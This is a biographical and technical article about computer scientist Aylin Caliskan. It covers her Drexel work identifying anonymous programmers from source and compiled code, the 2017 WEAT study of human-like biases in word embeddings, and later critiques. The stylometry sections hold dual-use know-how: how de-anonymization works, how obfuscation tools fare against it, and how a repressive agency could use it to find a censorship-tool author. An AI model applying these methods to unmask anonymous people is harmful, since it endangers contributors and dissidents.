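# Aylin Caliskan: from code stylometry at Drexel to AI bias research at the University of Washington

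## Education, appointments, honors and present role

Aylin Caliskan is a computer scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. In 2015, she and six colleagues published a method for identifying anonymous programmers from the style of their code. In 2017, with Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, she showed in the journal *Science* that software trained on ordinary text learns associations that psychologists had measured in people, including prejudices. She has since studied such associations in images and hiring tools, first at George Washington University and then in Seattle, and she also writes on AI policy.

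### Stylometry, classifiers, embeddings and bias

Stylometry is the statistical study of style, usually used to infer who wrote something. It depends more on counting than on reading for meaning, and measures features such as how often a writer uses a certain word, how long the sentences are and where the commas fall. Code stylometry applies the same approach to computer programs. Programming languages allow less variation in style than English, but programmers still differ, for instance, in how they name things and lay out a file. De-anonymization means working out who produced something published without a name. In her doctoral thesis, *Stylometric fingerprints and privacy behavior in textual data* (2015), Caliskan described how de-anonymizing code could help an investigator find out who wrote a piece of malware or settle a dispute over plagiarism or copyright, and how it threatens people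 who contribute anonymously to open-source software, whose code anyone may read.

Counting alone cannot identify an author, so researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to assign new items to categories. In authorship work, each example is a text or program labeled with its author's name. Researchers turn every example into a row of measurements, and the classifier finds patterns that separate one author from another. Given an unsigned file, it picks the author whose patterns fit best. To test its accuracy, researchers hold back some files of known authorship and count how often the classifier names the right person. The number of candidates matters a great deal, since a blind guess among ten people succeeds far more often than one among a thousand. A plain classifier can only choose among authors whose work it has already processed.

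An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image. A training program processes a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, so "coffee" ends up near "tea" and far from "gravel". Researchers can then measure how close two words are, usually by the angle between their lists, and treat closeness as a sign of association.

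In this research, a human-like bias is an association in a model that matches one measured in people. It is not a statistical error, since a model can be biased because it faithfully reproduces the patterns of its training text. Some of these biases are harmless. In AIhub's *Interview with Aylin Caliskan* (2023), Caliskan gave the example that people tend to find musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. Associations with social groups can do harm, depending on the context. She thought it practically and theoretically impossible to build a data set free of bias, and concluded that people will always have to manage it somehow.

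In Turkish, Caliskan's first language, the pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". Mary Lynn Lyke's *Disrupting Bias in AI*, published in the Information School's magazine in 2021, recounts how Caliskan typed two short Turkish sentences into Google Translate, one calling "o" a professor and the other a teacher. The program made the professor a man and the teacher a woman, though the Turkish specified neither gender. Researchers call what a system does in use its downstream behavior, as opposed to the associations inside its embeddings. One doesn't automatically follow from the other, so researchers have to test both.

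### Education and earlier posts

Caliskan studied information systems and robotics before she turned to language. Her curriculum vitae (Caliskan, 2021) lists two bachelor's degrees dated May 2009, one in information systems engineering from Istanbul Technical University and one in information systems from the State University of New York at Binghamton. She received a master's in robotics from the University of Pennsylvania in May 2011, with a thesis on how a robot perceives and grasps objects in a kitchen. With seven others, she also co-authored Pennsylvania's 2011 entry in a NASA competition, a vehicle for geological exploration. Little of this reappears directly in her later work, though the robotics degree involved machine learning and computer vision, and she returned to images a decade later.

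Caliskan earned a master's in computer science at Drexel University in Philadelphia in June 2013 and a doctorate there in June 2015. Her advisor was Rachel Greenstadt, a computer scientist who works on privacy and security. From June to August 2014, Caliskan was a visiting scholar at the United States Army Research Laboratory in Adelphi, Maryland, where she worked on the authorship of source code.

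Caliskan's thesis and her research papers from 2013 to 2015 carry the surname Caliskan-Islam, so anyone looking for them needs to search for that name too. Two papers from 2012 and those from 2016 onward carry Caliskan. The University of Washington Information School uses Caliskan throughout its list of her publications, including for the 2015 paper on programmers.

From September 2015 to June 2018 Caliskan was a postdoctoral researcher and fellow at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, which brings computer scientists together with people who study law and public policy. Her advisor was Narayanan, who had co-authored the 2015 paper with her. At Princeton she added bias in AI to her work on privacy and security. Narayanan later told the school's magazine, iNews (2021), that Caliskan had seen the importance of the topic in 2015, "when there were relatively few people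 thinking about it." As her former advisor and co-author he is not a neutral source, but the dates support his account reasonably well. Caliskan was presenting the work on bias at a privacy workshop by July 2016, nine months before it appeared in *Science*.

Caliskan joined the computer science department at George Washington University, in Washington, D.C., as an assistant professor in July 2018, directly after her Princeton post ended. She had spoken there that spring, as well as at seven other universities, including Yale and ETH Zurich. She was still working on both code stylometry and AI bias, and in August she gave a talk on each, on consecutive days, at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. The first, with Greenstadt, was on de-anonymizing programmers, and the second presented AI as a mirror of society.

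At George Washington University, Caliskan taught a general machine learning course and one called Bias in AI, which had 12 students in spring 2019 and 22 a year later. In July 2019 she also became a core faculty member of the university's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, which the Knight Foundation funds. Two students from this period also contributed to her later research. Ryan Steed, then an undergraduate, worked with her on bias in images. Robert Wolfe began a doctorate under her in 2020 and continued it at the University of Washington.

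Caliskan left George Washington University in August 2021 and started at the University of Washington Information School the next month, again as an assistant professor. She joined a new research group, Responsible AI Systems & Experiences, which studies how intelligent information systems interact with society. She described her subject in the university's *New Faculty Spotlight* as "implicit machine cognition", meaning how associations pass from human society into AI.

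### Present role

Caliskan announces on her web page that she has been promoted to associate professor with tenure. The promotion is fairly recent, since a 2024 news report that she shared online still called her an assistant professor. She still holds the appointment at the end of 2026, and the University of Washington Information School scheduled a "Celebration of Tenure" for her and a colleague, Marika Cifor, on December 4. The school teaches informatics, library science, information management and museum studies, a broader range of subjects than a computer science department covers. Caliskan also has a secondary appointment, as an adjunct, in the university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering.

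She also co-directs the university's Tech Policy Lab, which brings technical researchers together with legal scholars and tries to make their work useful to policymakers. The lab has produced case studies for teaching technology policy in universities and government, and a volume of 19 short stories about AI in different cultures. In September 2025 the Tech Policy Lab (2025) also named Ryan Calo, a law professor, and Yoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher, as co-directors.

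Outside the university, Caliskan is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, D.C. Her fellowship is in the Center for Technology Innovation, which works on technology policy within the Governance Studies program, according to Brookings' *Aylin Caliskan*. She became a fellow in 2021 and a senior fellow in 2025.

Caliskan's current roles also include program co-chair of the 2026 Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), set for October in Malmö, Sweden. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery run the conference jointly. Program chairs organize the review of submissions and decide which papers to accept. Caliskan's web page lists 16 AIES papers from 2021 to 2026.

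### Honors and grants

Caliskan's early awards came from privacy researchers. In 2012 "Use Fewer Instances of the Letter 'i'", a paper on helping writers disguise their style, won the Andreas Pfitzmann Best Student Paper Award at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Caliskan was the third of the paper's five authors, with Andrew McDonald first and Greenstadt last. This was her first award, and it recognized work on defeating stylometry. Three years later, she made her name with a paper that extended stylometry. In 2016 she won the Best Talk Award at HotPETs, the symposium's workshop for new ideas, for "A Story of Discrimination and Unfairness", which presented the research on bias in language models that she, Bryson and Narayanan published in *Science* the following April.

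In 2017, Stanford University selected Caliskan for Rising Stars in EECS (electrical engineering and computer science), a career workshop for women about to seek faculty posts. In 2023, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest meetings, chose her for an Early Career Spotlight, for which she wrote and presented a survey called "Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics". The same year, the organization Women in AI Ethics put her on its list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics.

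The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, has funded Caliskan's research at both George Washington University and the University of Washington. The first award was a one-year grant of $192,000, with Caliskan as the only principal investigator. According to George Washington University's *Dr. Caliskan awarded NIST grant to study biases in AI visual semantics* (2020), the project studied how people and machines learn bias from images, with and without accompanying language. The second award, made in 2023, was $1,043,249 for "Human-AI Bias Interaction in Decision Making", according to the University of Washington Information School's *Grants & Awards*. Judging by its title, this project covers both the model and the people who use it to make decisions.

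In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Caliskan a CAREER Award, a five-year grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. Her project is titled "The Impact of Associations and Biases in Generative AI on Society". The school reports the amount as $603,342 in its list of grants, but as $355,237 for 2024 to 2029 in its overview of research in *AI and Data Science*. NSF often pays long grants in installments, so the smaller figure may be what it had paid when the overview was written.

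Caliskan's newest award, from 2026, comes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. Sources differ on its amount and title. The school's list of grants shows $500,000 for "Large Language Model Safety in Inference-Time Motivated Reasoning", with Calo and Emma Spiro, an Information School professor, as additional researchers. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports $300,000 for "Towards Understanding Motivated Reasoning in LLMs". Schmidt Sciences and Caliskan both use the first title, so it is probably correct, but the amount remains unclear.

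The money comes from a Schmidt Sciences program on the science of trustworthy AI. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the funder argues that companies have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety research than for better products, so philanthropy should support academics who do it. Caliskan's project is about motivated reasoning, the human habit of weighing evidence to suit a conclusion one already favors. Caliskan and Spiro, with Saloni Dash and Amélie Reymond, had already found a version of it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when the models were instructed to play a particular character. The new project is to establish when and why models reason this way at "inference time", when a trained model is working out an answer, with the aim of making their reasoning more accurate and fair.

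## Drexel: identifying programmers by their coding style

### Greenstadt's laboratory

At Drexel, Caliskan worked in the Privacy, Security and Automation Lab, which Rachel Greenstadt directed. The lab dates from 2008 and used machine learning to support decisions about privacy and security, according to Brennan and Greenstadt's *Deceiving Authorship Detection* (2011). In December 2011 its members released JStylo, a stylometry program for identifying the author of a text, and Anonymouth, which suggests changes that would hide the author. According to Drexel University's *Engineers release authorship software*, JStylo could pick the right writer out of 40 with 80 to 85% accuracy, given a sample of about 6,500 words. Caliskan's prize-winning 2012 paper was about Anonymouth. In another paper that year, she and Greenstadt studied text that software had translated into other languages and back,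 a quick way to disguise its style. An analyst can often guess which languages the text passed through, but *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) notes that this alone doesn't expose the author.

In *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues looked for people who ran several accounts on underground forums, where members traded stolen credit cards and hacking tools. They used leaked copies of four forums, in Russian, German and English. About 85% of the pairs of accounts that their program flagged belonged to one person, and it found about 82% of all such pairs. On a German forum called Carders, they discovered at least ten new pairs and one user who was creating accounts to sell. In *Privacy Detective* (2014), Caliskan-Islam, Walsh and Greenstadt scored Twitter users by how much private information they posted. A user's score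 correlated with their friends' scores but not with their number of followers. The researchers suggested that people pick up privacy habits from one another, but people may also choose friends who already share their habits. Caliskan's thesis, *Stylometric fingerprints and privacy behavior in textual data*, combined this research with her work on code, treating both as ways to infer human behavior from text.

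### The 2015 study of source code

Caliskan presented her best-known stylometry paper, *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015), at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2015. She and her coauthors wanted to find out how many programmers a classifier could tell apart by style alone. The team included Greenstadt and Narayanan, as well as Richard Harang and Clare Voss of the US Army Research Laboratory.

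A classifier meant to recognize coding style can easily learn to separate code by what it does instead. If Alice writes a project's network code and Bob writes its user interface, a program can tell their files apart without learning anything about style. The team therefore used C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone works on the same problems in the same order. They took nine solutions from each programmer, each about 70 lines long, trained the classifier on eight and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this until they had tested it on every problem. Since the training data never included the test problem, the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing a solution.

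They measured three kinds of feature. Lexical features cover the words in a program, such as variable names and the number of times "while" appears. Layout features cover spacing, such as whether the programmer indents with tabs and puts an opening brace on a new line. Syntactic features describe the program's grammar and come from its abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit inside one another. In *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Caliskan compared this tree to the parse tree of a sentence. The function below, simplified from an example in the paper, returns −1 if a number is out of range and otherwise passes the number to another function.

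```
int foo(int x) {
    if (x < 0 || x > MAX)
        return -1;
    return bar(x);
}
```

Someone who wanted to disguise this code might rename everything and remove the line breaks:

```
int a(int b){if(b<0||b>C)return -1;return d(b);}
```

The lexical and layout features have changed, but the tree has the same shape. It still contains an "if" whose condition joins two comparisons with "or", a return inside the "if" and another return after it. A different programmer might have checked that the number was in range, called the second function inside the "if" and returned −1 at the end. That version would behave identically but have a different tree. The team counted how often each type of node appeared in the tree, and recorded its depth and which nodes were connected. Pairs of connected nodes were the most informative features, and in most cases they worked nearly as well alone as the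 full set.

For 250 programmers, all this came to about 120,000 features. That is too many, because a rare word can point to one person purely by chance. The team cut the number down with information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the author:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Here A is the author, M is the feature and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If all 250 programmers used tabs equally often, finding tabs in a file would not reduce the uncertainty about its author, and the gain would be zero. The team kept only the 928 features with a gain above zero. Of these, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout and the rest were lexical. The team acknowledged a weakness in the method, which scores each feature separately and so discards any that are informative only in combination.

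The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. A decision tree (unrelated to a syntax tree) is a series of yes-or-no questions about a file's features that ends in an author's name. The training program builds each tree from a random sample of the files and considers only a small random set of features for each question, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Each tree then casts one vote, and the classifier outputs the name with the most votes.

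### How well it worked

The classifier identified the right author 95% of the time among 250 programmers who had solved the same nine problems. With 250 programmers from mixed years, accuracy was 98%, but the team suspected that differences between the problems had helped. For 1,600 programmers, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report an accuracy of 94% in the abstract and 92.83% in the text. Either result was a large advance on the biggest earlier study they cite, which reached 67.2% with 46 programmers.

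Most of this accuracy came from the syntax. In a test with 62 programmers, the classifier scored 97.67% with every feature, 88.89% without the syntactic ones and 96.06% with the syntactic ones alone. This explains why simple disguises failed. When the team ran the code of 20 programmers through Stunnix, a commercial tool that changes names and strips comments and spaces, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A more drastic tool, Tigress, rewrites functions so that their original structure disappears. It cut accuracy from 95.91% to 67.22%, but it also turned one 21-line program into 537 unreadable lines and made programs run nine times slower.

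Better programmers were easier to identify. On seven easy problems, the classifier was 95.62% accurate for contestants who went on to solve harder ones and 91.24% accurate for those who did not. Harder problems also revealed more style, and accuracy for the same advanced group rose to 99.31% on them. In Drexel University's *Dusting for Cyber Fingerprints*, Caliskan concluded that even a little code from a "master cybercriminal" could help investigators. That may be optimistic, since criminals, unlike contestants, have a reason to hide their style.

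In all these tests, the real author was among the candidates. To detect code by anyone else, the team measured confidence as the share of trees that voted for the winning name. They trained a classifier on 30 programmers and gave it 420 files by 30 other people. It attributed every file to one of the original 30, but its confidence never rose above 14.7%, so a threshold of 15% rejected all 420 files. The same threshold also rejected six of 150 files by the known programmers, four of which the classifier had attributed correctly. An investigator couldn't simply reuse this threshold in another case. In the team's later work on compiled programs, with 100 candidates and a different measure of confidence, the best threshold was about 72%.

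A reader who commented on Caliskan's blog post raised a more serious doubt. The reader had entered Code Jam several times and started every solution from the same skeleton, with ready-made code for reading files and printing results. A classifier could recognize the skeleton and would then do much worse on the reader's other code. Giving everyone the same problems doesn't remove this effect. The team identified 96% of 25 contestants across a two-year gap, but those files also came from Code Jam, so the contestants may have kept their skeletons. Code from outside the contest would be a better test, and the team's next study included some.

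### Compiled programs

People usually receive software in compiled form. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into instructions for a processor and discards the comments, the layout and most of the names. Many people assumed that it also discarded the programmer's style. In December 2015, soon after Caliskan moved to Princeton, she and her colleagues released a first paper on whether style survives compilation. They presented a much-revised version at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2018.

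In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues identified programmers from compiled files. They used disassemblers, which list the processor's instructions in readable form, and a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code. The reconstruction is clumsy, with about 900 lines for a 70-line original, but it has a syntax tree. The team extracted about 705,000 features for 100 programmers, and a classifier using all of them was just over 30% accurate. Selecting features by information gain cut the list to under 2,000 and raised accuracy to 90%. Removing features that duplicated one another left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%. The same 53 features worked equally well on a new set of 100 programmers, so the team had not simply fitted them to the first group.

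Accuracy was 83% with 600 programmers. In the first version of the study, it was 78% with 100 programmers and 52% with 600, according to Caliskan's CITP post *When coding style survives compilation*.

Style survives compilation because a compiler has to preserve what the program does. The programmer chooses the operations, their order, and the arrangement of branches and loops, and many of these choices leave traces in the compiled instructions. The compiler changes how they appear, but it follows fixed rules, so programs written in different styles usually still differ afterwards. The team checked this by comparing the features of the original source code with those of the decompiled code. The average similarity was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical. They then trained a model to predict the original features from the decompiled ones, and its predictions scored 0.81, which showed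 that most of the information was still there in altered form.

Compilers can also optimize a program, rearranging it to run faster. The strongest setting reduced accuracy for 100 programmers from 96% to 89%. Removing the table of names that compilers often leave in a file reduced accuracy more, by 24%. In all these tests the researchers knew which compiler and settings had produced the files. They argued that an investigator could work this out, since earlier research had identified compilers with over 90% accuracy.

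The team also tested code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. They looked for popular projects with a single contributor, checked by hand for borrowed code and compiled what they could. Among 50 programmers, the classifier was right 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so style clearly isn't just a product of the contest, but the same method reached 99% with 20 contestants and 96% with 100. The team attributed the lower accuracy to borrowed code and the small number of samples. Contest skeletons may also explain some of the gap, because ways of handling files were among the most revealing features in the contest data. The 65% may even overstate how well the classifier recognized style, since each GitHub programmer worked on different projects and it could have picked up on their subjects.

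The researchers also tried their method on 13 programs by four members of a leaked hacker forum, Nulled.IO. They identified three of the members correctly and recognized the fourth, who had only one program, as an unknown author. A sample of four people is too small to be much of a test.

### Limits and dual use

Caliskan and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. Their method needs a list of suspects and samples of each suspect's code. It assumes that one person wrote each file, though teams write most commercial software, and the researchers could not be sure that every contestant had worked alone. They did not test heavily disguised code, which is common in malware, and thought that style was unlikely to provide a "smoking gun" there. Slashdot's *Researchers Use Machine-Learning Techniques To De-Anonymize Coders* (2018) points out that the method might also fail on a single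 fragment from a new GitHub account, because the analyst would have nothing to compare it with.

Within those limits, the technique has some fairly harmless uses. In CITP's *We can de-anonymize programmers from coding style. What are the implications?*, Caliskan imagined a first-year student whose programming suddenly improves. Ordinary plagiarism software would find no copied code, because the assignments have changed since last year. Stylometry could pick out the older student whose style is closest, and the teacher could call both in for "gentle questioning". Copyright disputes are easier to resolve this way, since they often involve only two possible authors. In the 2015 study, the classifier separated 60 such pairs without an error.

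In the same post, Caliskan called the method "a double-edged sword" and brought up Saeed Malekpour, a programmer whom an Iranian court sentenced to death over software used on pornographic websites. Stylometry played no part in his case, but she thought it would work equally well in similar ones. The 2018 paper describes an agency in an oppressive state that wants to find whoever wrote a tool for evading censorship. Such an agency may well have the list of suspects that the method requires.

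The people with the most to fear from being identified also find it hard to protect themselves. A criminal can make code unreadable with a tool like Tigress and lose little, but open-source contributors can't do this because other people have to read and maintain their code. In their 2018 paper, the researchers advised programmers who need anonymity to keep no public code, never release several programs under one identity, and vary their style and even their programming language. Few people could work like that for long, and the researchers admitted that even careful programmers might want to build a reputation.

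Greenstadt and Caliskan brought the subject to a wider audience in a DEF CON talk on August 10, 2018. The talk's published summary, *De-anonymizing Programmers from Source Code and Binaries*, was addressed to people who release code under pseudonyms and might wrongly think they are anonymous. *WIRED* covered the talk, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) relayed *WIRED*'s report in *Identifying Programmers by Their Coding Style*.

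### Code written by AI

AI now writes a great deal of code, and researchers have begun trying to identify which model wrote a given piece. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), which reviews Caliskan's feature set among earlier techniques, tried to tell five large language models apart. It succeeded 95.4% of the time, according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026). *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy with 20 models, and *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences between four models across four programming languages.

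Models are convenient to study because researchers can generate as many code samples as a classifier needs, while most people leave only a few. But companies keep releasing new models, and *AICD Bench* (2026) calls it increasingly impractical to identify individual ones. It sets the easier task of identifying a model's family. Neither task identifies the person who asked for the code. When a person and a model write a program together, the classifier must separate two styles, and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* lists such joint authorship among the problems researchers still need to study.

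AI may also give open-source programmers a way to hide their coding style, which they previously lacked. At the end of the 2015 paper, Caliskan's team hoped to find a way to remove style from code automatically while keeping it readable and working. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to evade a random forest classifier, and found it difficult to keep the programs working. This is probably less of an obstacle now, because both models are several generations old and current ones write much more reliable code. A better method would still come too late for anonymous code that is already public, because anyone may have kept a copy of the original.

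## Princeton: measuring human bias in word embeddings

### How the collaboration formed

Caliskan and Narayanan, who had already worked together on the study of programmers, wrote their paper on bias with Joanna Bryson, a reader (a senior academic rank) at the University of Bath in England and an affiliate of the Princeton center. Bryson had lectured since 2001 on the idea that people learn what words mean from how others use them, and she and her undergraduates had looked for human biases in word statistics. Bryson (2016) called her first attempt, from 2008, only semi-successful, and wrote that Caliskan and Narayanan had moved the work "way further than I could have on my own."

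Other groups had similar ideas. Around the time of Caliskan's prize-winning HotPETs talk in July 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues, of Boston University and Microsoft, released a method for removing gender bias from embeddings, and Bryson admitted to getting "somewhat scooped." In August, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) released their own draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The final version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), appeared in *Science* on April 14, 2017. A paper in *Cognition* that also connected word embeddings with the IAT had gone online a few days earlier.

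### The Implicit Association Test

Researchers use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words on a screen. Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced it in 1998, and one of their first examples used flowers and insects. In one round, participants group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words. In another, they group flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round. The effect size is the difference between the average log-transformed response times in the two rounds, divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size for Greenwald's 32 participants was 1.35.

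The test behind this result compares two pairings with two others, so it can't show how people feel about flowers alone. For this reason, the common summary "flowers are more pleasant than insects" isn't quite right, as Bryson (2017) pointed out on her blog. The test that she, Caliskan and Narayanan built from the original has the same limitation.

### The WEAT, step by step

An embedding has no reaction times, so the team used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two words' lists of numbers:

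cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The first step is to score each target word w by its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

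A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

In an invented example, "rose" scores 0.10, "daisy" 0.14, "ant" −0.06 and "moth" −0.02. The flowers average 0.12 and the insects −0.04, a difference of 0.16. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.095, so the effect size is 0.16 divided by 0.095, or about 1.7. Because the standard deviation covers both sets together, a WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2, however far apart the sets are.

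The last step is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. Its statistic is the difference between the two sets' total scores:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The test pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and finds the share of these divisions that give a larger result than the real one:

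p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

In the toy example, S is 0.32, and none of the other five ways of dividing the words gives a higher value. But with only six possible divisions, the actual one would have the highest value by chance one time in six, so four words are too few to establish anything. The real flower test used 25 words on each side, which allow more than 100 trillion divisions.

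### Results

The team downloaded an embedding that the makers of GloVe, a widely used embedding method, had already trained on 840 billion words of web text. It represents each word by 300 numbers. Using an existing embedding kept the researchers from influencing it, and meant that any bias they found might also be present in products built on it. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, dropping names that were too rare in the web text. As a check, they repeated everything with an embedding trained by another method, word2vec, on about 100 billion words of Google News.

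| Targets | Attributes | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
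| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter list | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Math / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

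With GloVe, all ten effects were large, statistically significant and in the expected direction. IAT effect sizes describe variation in people's response times, while WEAT effect sizes describe variation among words, and Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the two directly. The career and family row therefore doesn't show that the embedding was more than twice as biased as people. With word2vec, the age effect disappeared and the first racial effect fell by more than half. The team pointed out that names are rarer in the smaller news collection, which makes the names' embeddings less reliable.

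In the hiring study in the table, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the WEAT, the same names were also closer to pleasant words. This fits the theory that implicit bias contributed to the employers' choices, but the evidence is indirect because the embedding came from web text, not from those employers.

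The team also compared the embedding with employment data. For 50 occupations, they calculated how much closer each word was to female terms than to male ones and divided by the spread of its similarities to all those terms. The result correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each US occupation in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. Caliskan told Popular Science that she hadn't expected such a close match from such noisy data. Some of the noise came from the job titles, because the embedding covered only single words and the team had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

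The paper's only evidence from a working product was a translation test like the one with the Turkish professor and teacher. Google Translate made a doctor male and a nurse female when translating from Turkish, Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. The team did not measure how often such errors occurred or trace them to a particular embedding.

### What the authors took it to mean

The 2016 draft claimed that bias and meaning are the same thing, a stronger claim than the published paper made. Narayanan repeated it in CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, arguing that "debiasing" an embedding would necessarily damage its representation of meaning. He preferred to leave the embedding alone and control what a system did with it, much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases.

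Hal Daumé III, a specialist in language processing, objected in the comments that gender might be correlated with "doctor" and "nurse" without being part of what either word means. Bryson conceded that it might be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning", but she still held that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use. On that view, if people mostly use "nurse" in contexts that suggest a woman, the expectation of a woman is part of the word's meaning. The disagreement is largely about how to define "meaning", which the experiments can't settle.

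The historian Ben Schmidt also objected to the team's proposal that researchers should rule out simple transmission through language before looking for other causes of prejudice. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, Schmidt (2016) replied that finding bias in language doesn't make language its default source, since prejudiced people would also produce prejudiced text. He added that telling engineers to consult ethicists before altering an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. The *Science* paper no longer equated bias with meaning, but it kept the proposal about the origins of prejudice. Bryson qualified that proposal in her 2017 post, writing that the team had shown that children could pick up prejudice from language alone, not that they do.

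In the same post, Bryson used left-handedness to answer people who thought the team had proved prejudices true. IAT researchers have found that people associate the right hand with good and the left with bad. This association survives in the culture although it isn't true and hardly anyone in Europe has believed it for centuries. The occupation data are different, since women do hold most jobs in some fields. But an accurate figure for who does a job today doesn't show who could or should do it, and Bryson noted that society had deliberately decided to let women have careers.

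Bryson therefore wanted AI systems to have both implicit knowledge, learned from text, and explicit rules that people could inspect. In a separate Q&A, she described a program that drafts "the typical programmer likes to tie his tie in a knot" and then applies a rule that changes "his" to "their". She also worried about who would choose the new norms if technology companies edited the language itself. Caliskan put more weight on measurement, telling Popular Science that machines are not neutral and that people have to quantify bias before they can remove it.

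The paper has been cited 2,169 times, according to the University of Bath's record. Researchers have used versions of the WEAT to study historical texts, court opinions and clinical notes, as well as other AI models.

### Word lists and geometry

One criticism of the WEAT is that its results can depend on the choice of words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) showed that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results were highly significant, so a researcher could choose words to get a desired answer. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had partly guarded against this by using groups of words, which average out individual quirks, and by taking them from published studies. That makes cherry-picking harder, but published lists can still be poor. The 2019 paper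 also showed mathematically that the WEAT can report an effect even for words with no bias, because an embedding partly reflects how common a word is. A null result is also hard to interpret because, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes, the WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but can't prove that none does.

Another problem is the shape of the embedding space. Cosine similarity works best when words are spread fairly evenly in all directions. In many models they crowd into a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, so that nearly every pair of words looks similar. Caliskan knew of this problem, and a 2022 paper that she wrote with Robert Wolfe is among those that *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites for it. In August 2026, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating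 WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested a correction called whitening. It subtracts the average embedding μ from each word's embedding x and rescales the result so that variation is equal in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The correction matters most for a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which randomly chosen embeddings had an average similarity of 0.997. Whitening reduced that average to 0.001, and the model's similarity scores then matched human judgments much better.

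Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Whitening did not change whether 48 of the 70 results were significant, but 12 stopped being significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 were racial associations. In GPT-2, the link between instruments and pleasantness went from −0.87 to 1.05, so before whitening the test had shown the reverse of one of the best-established human associations.

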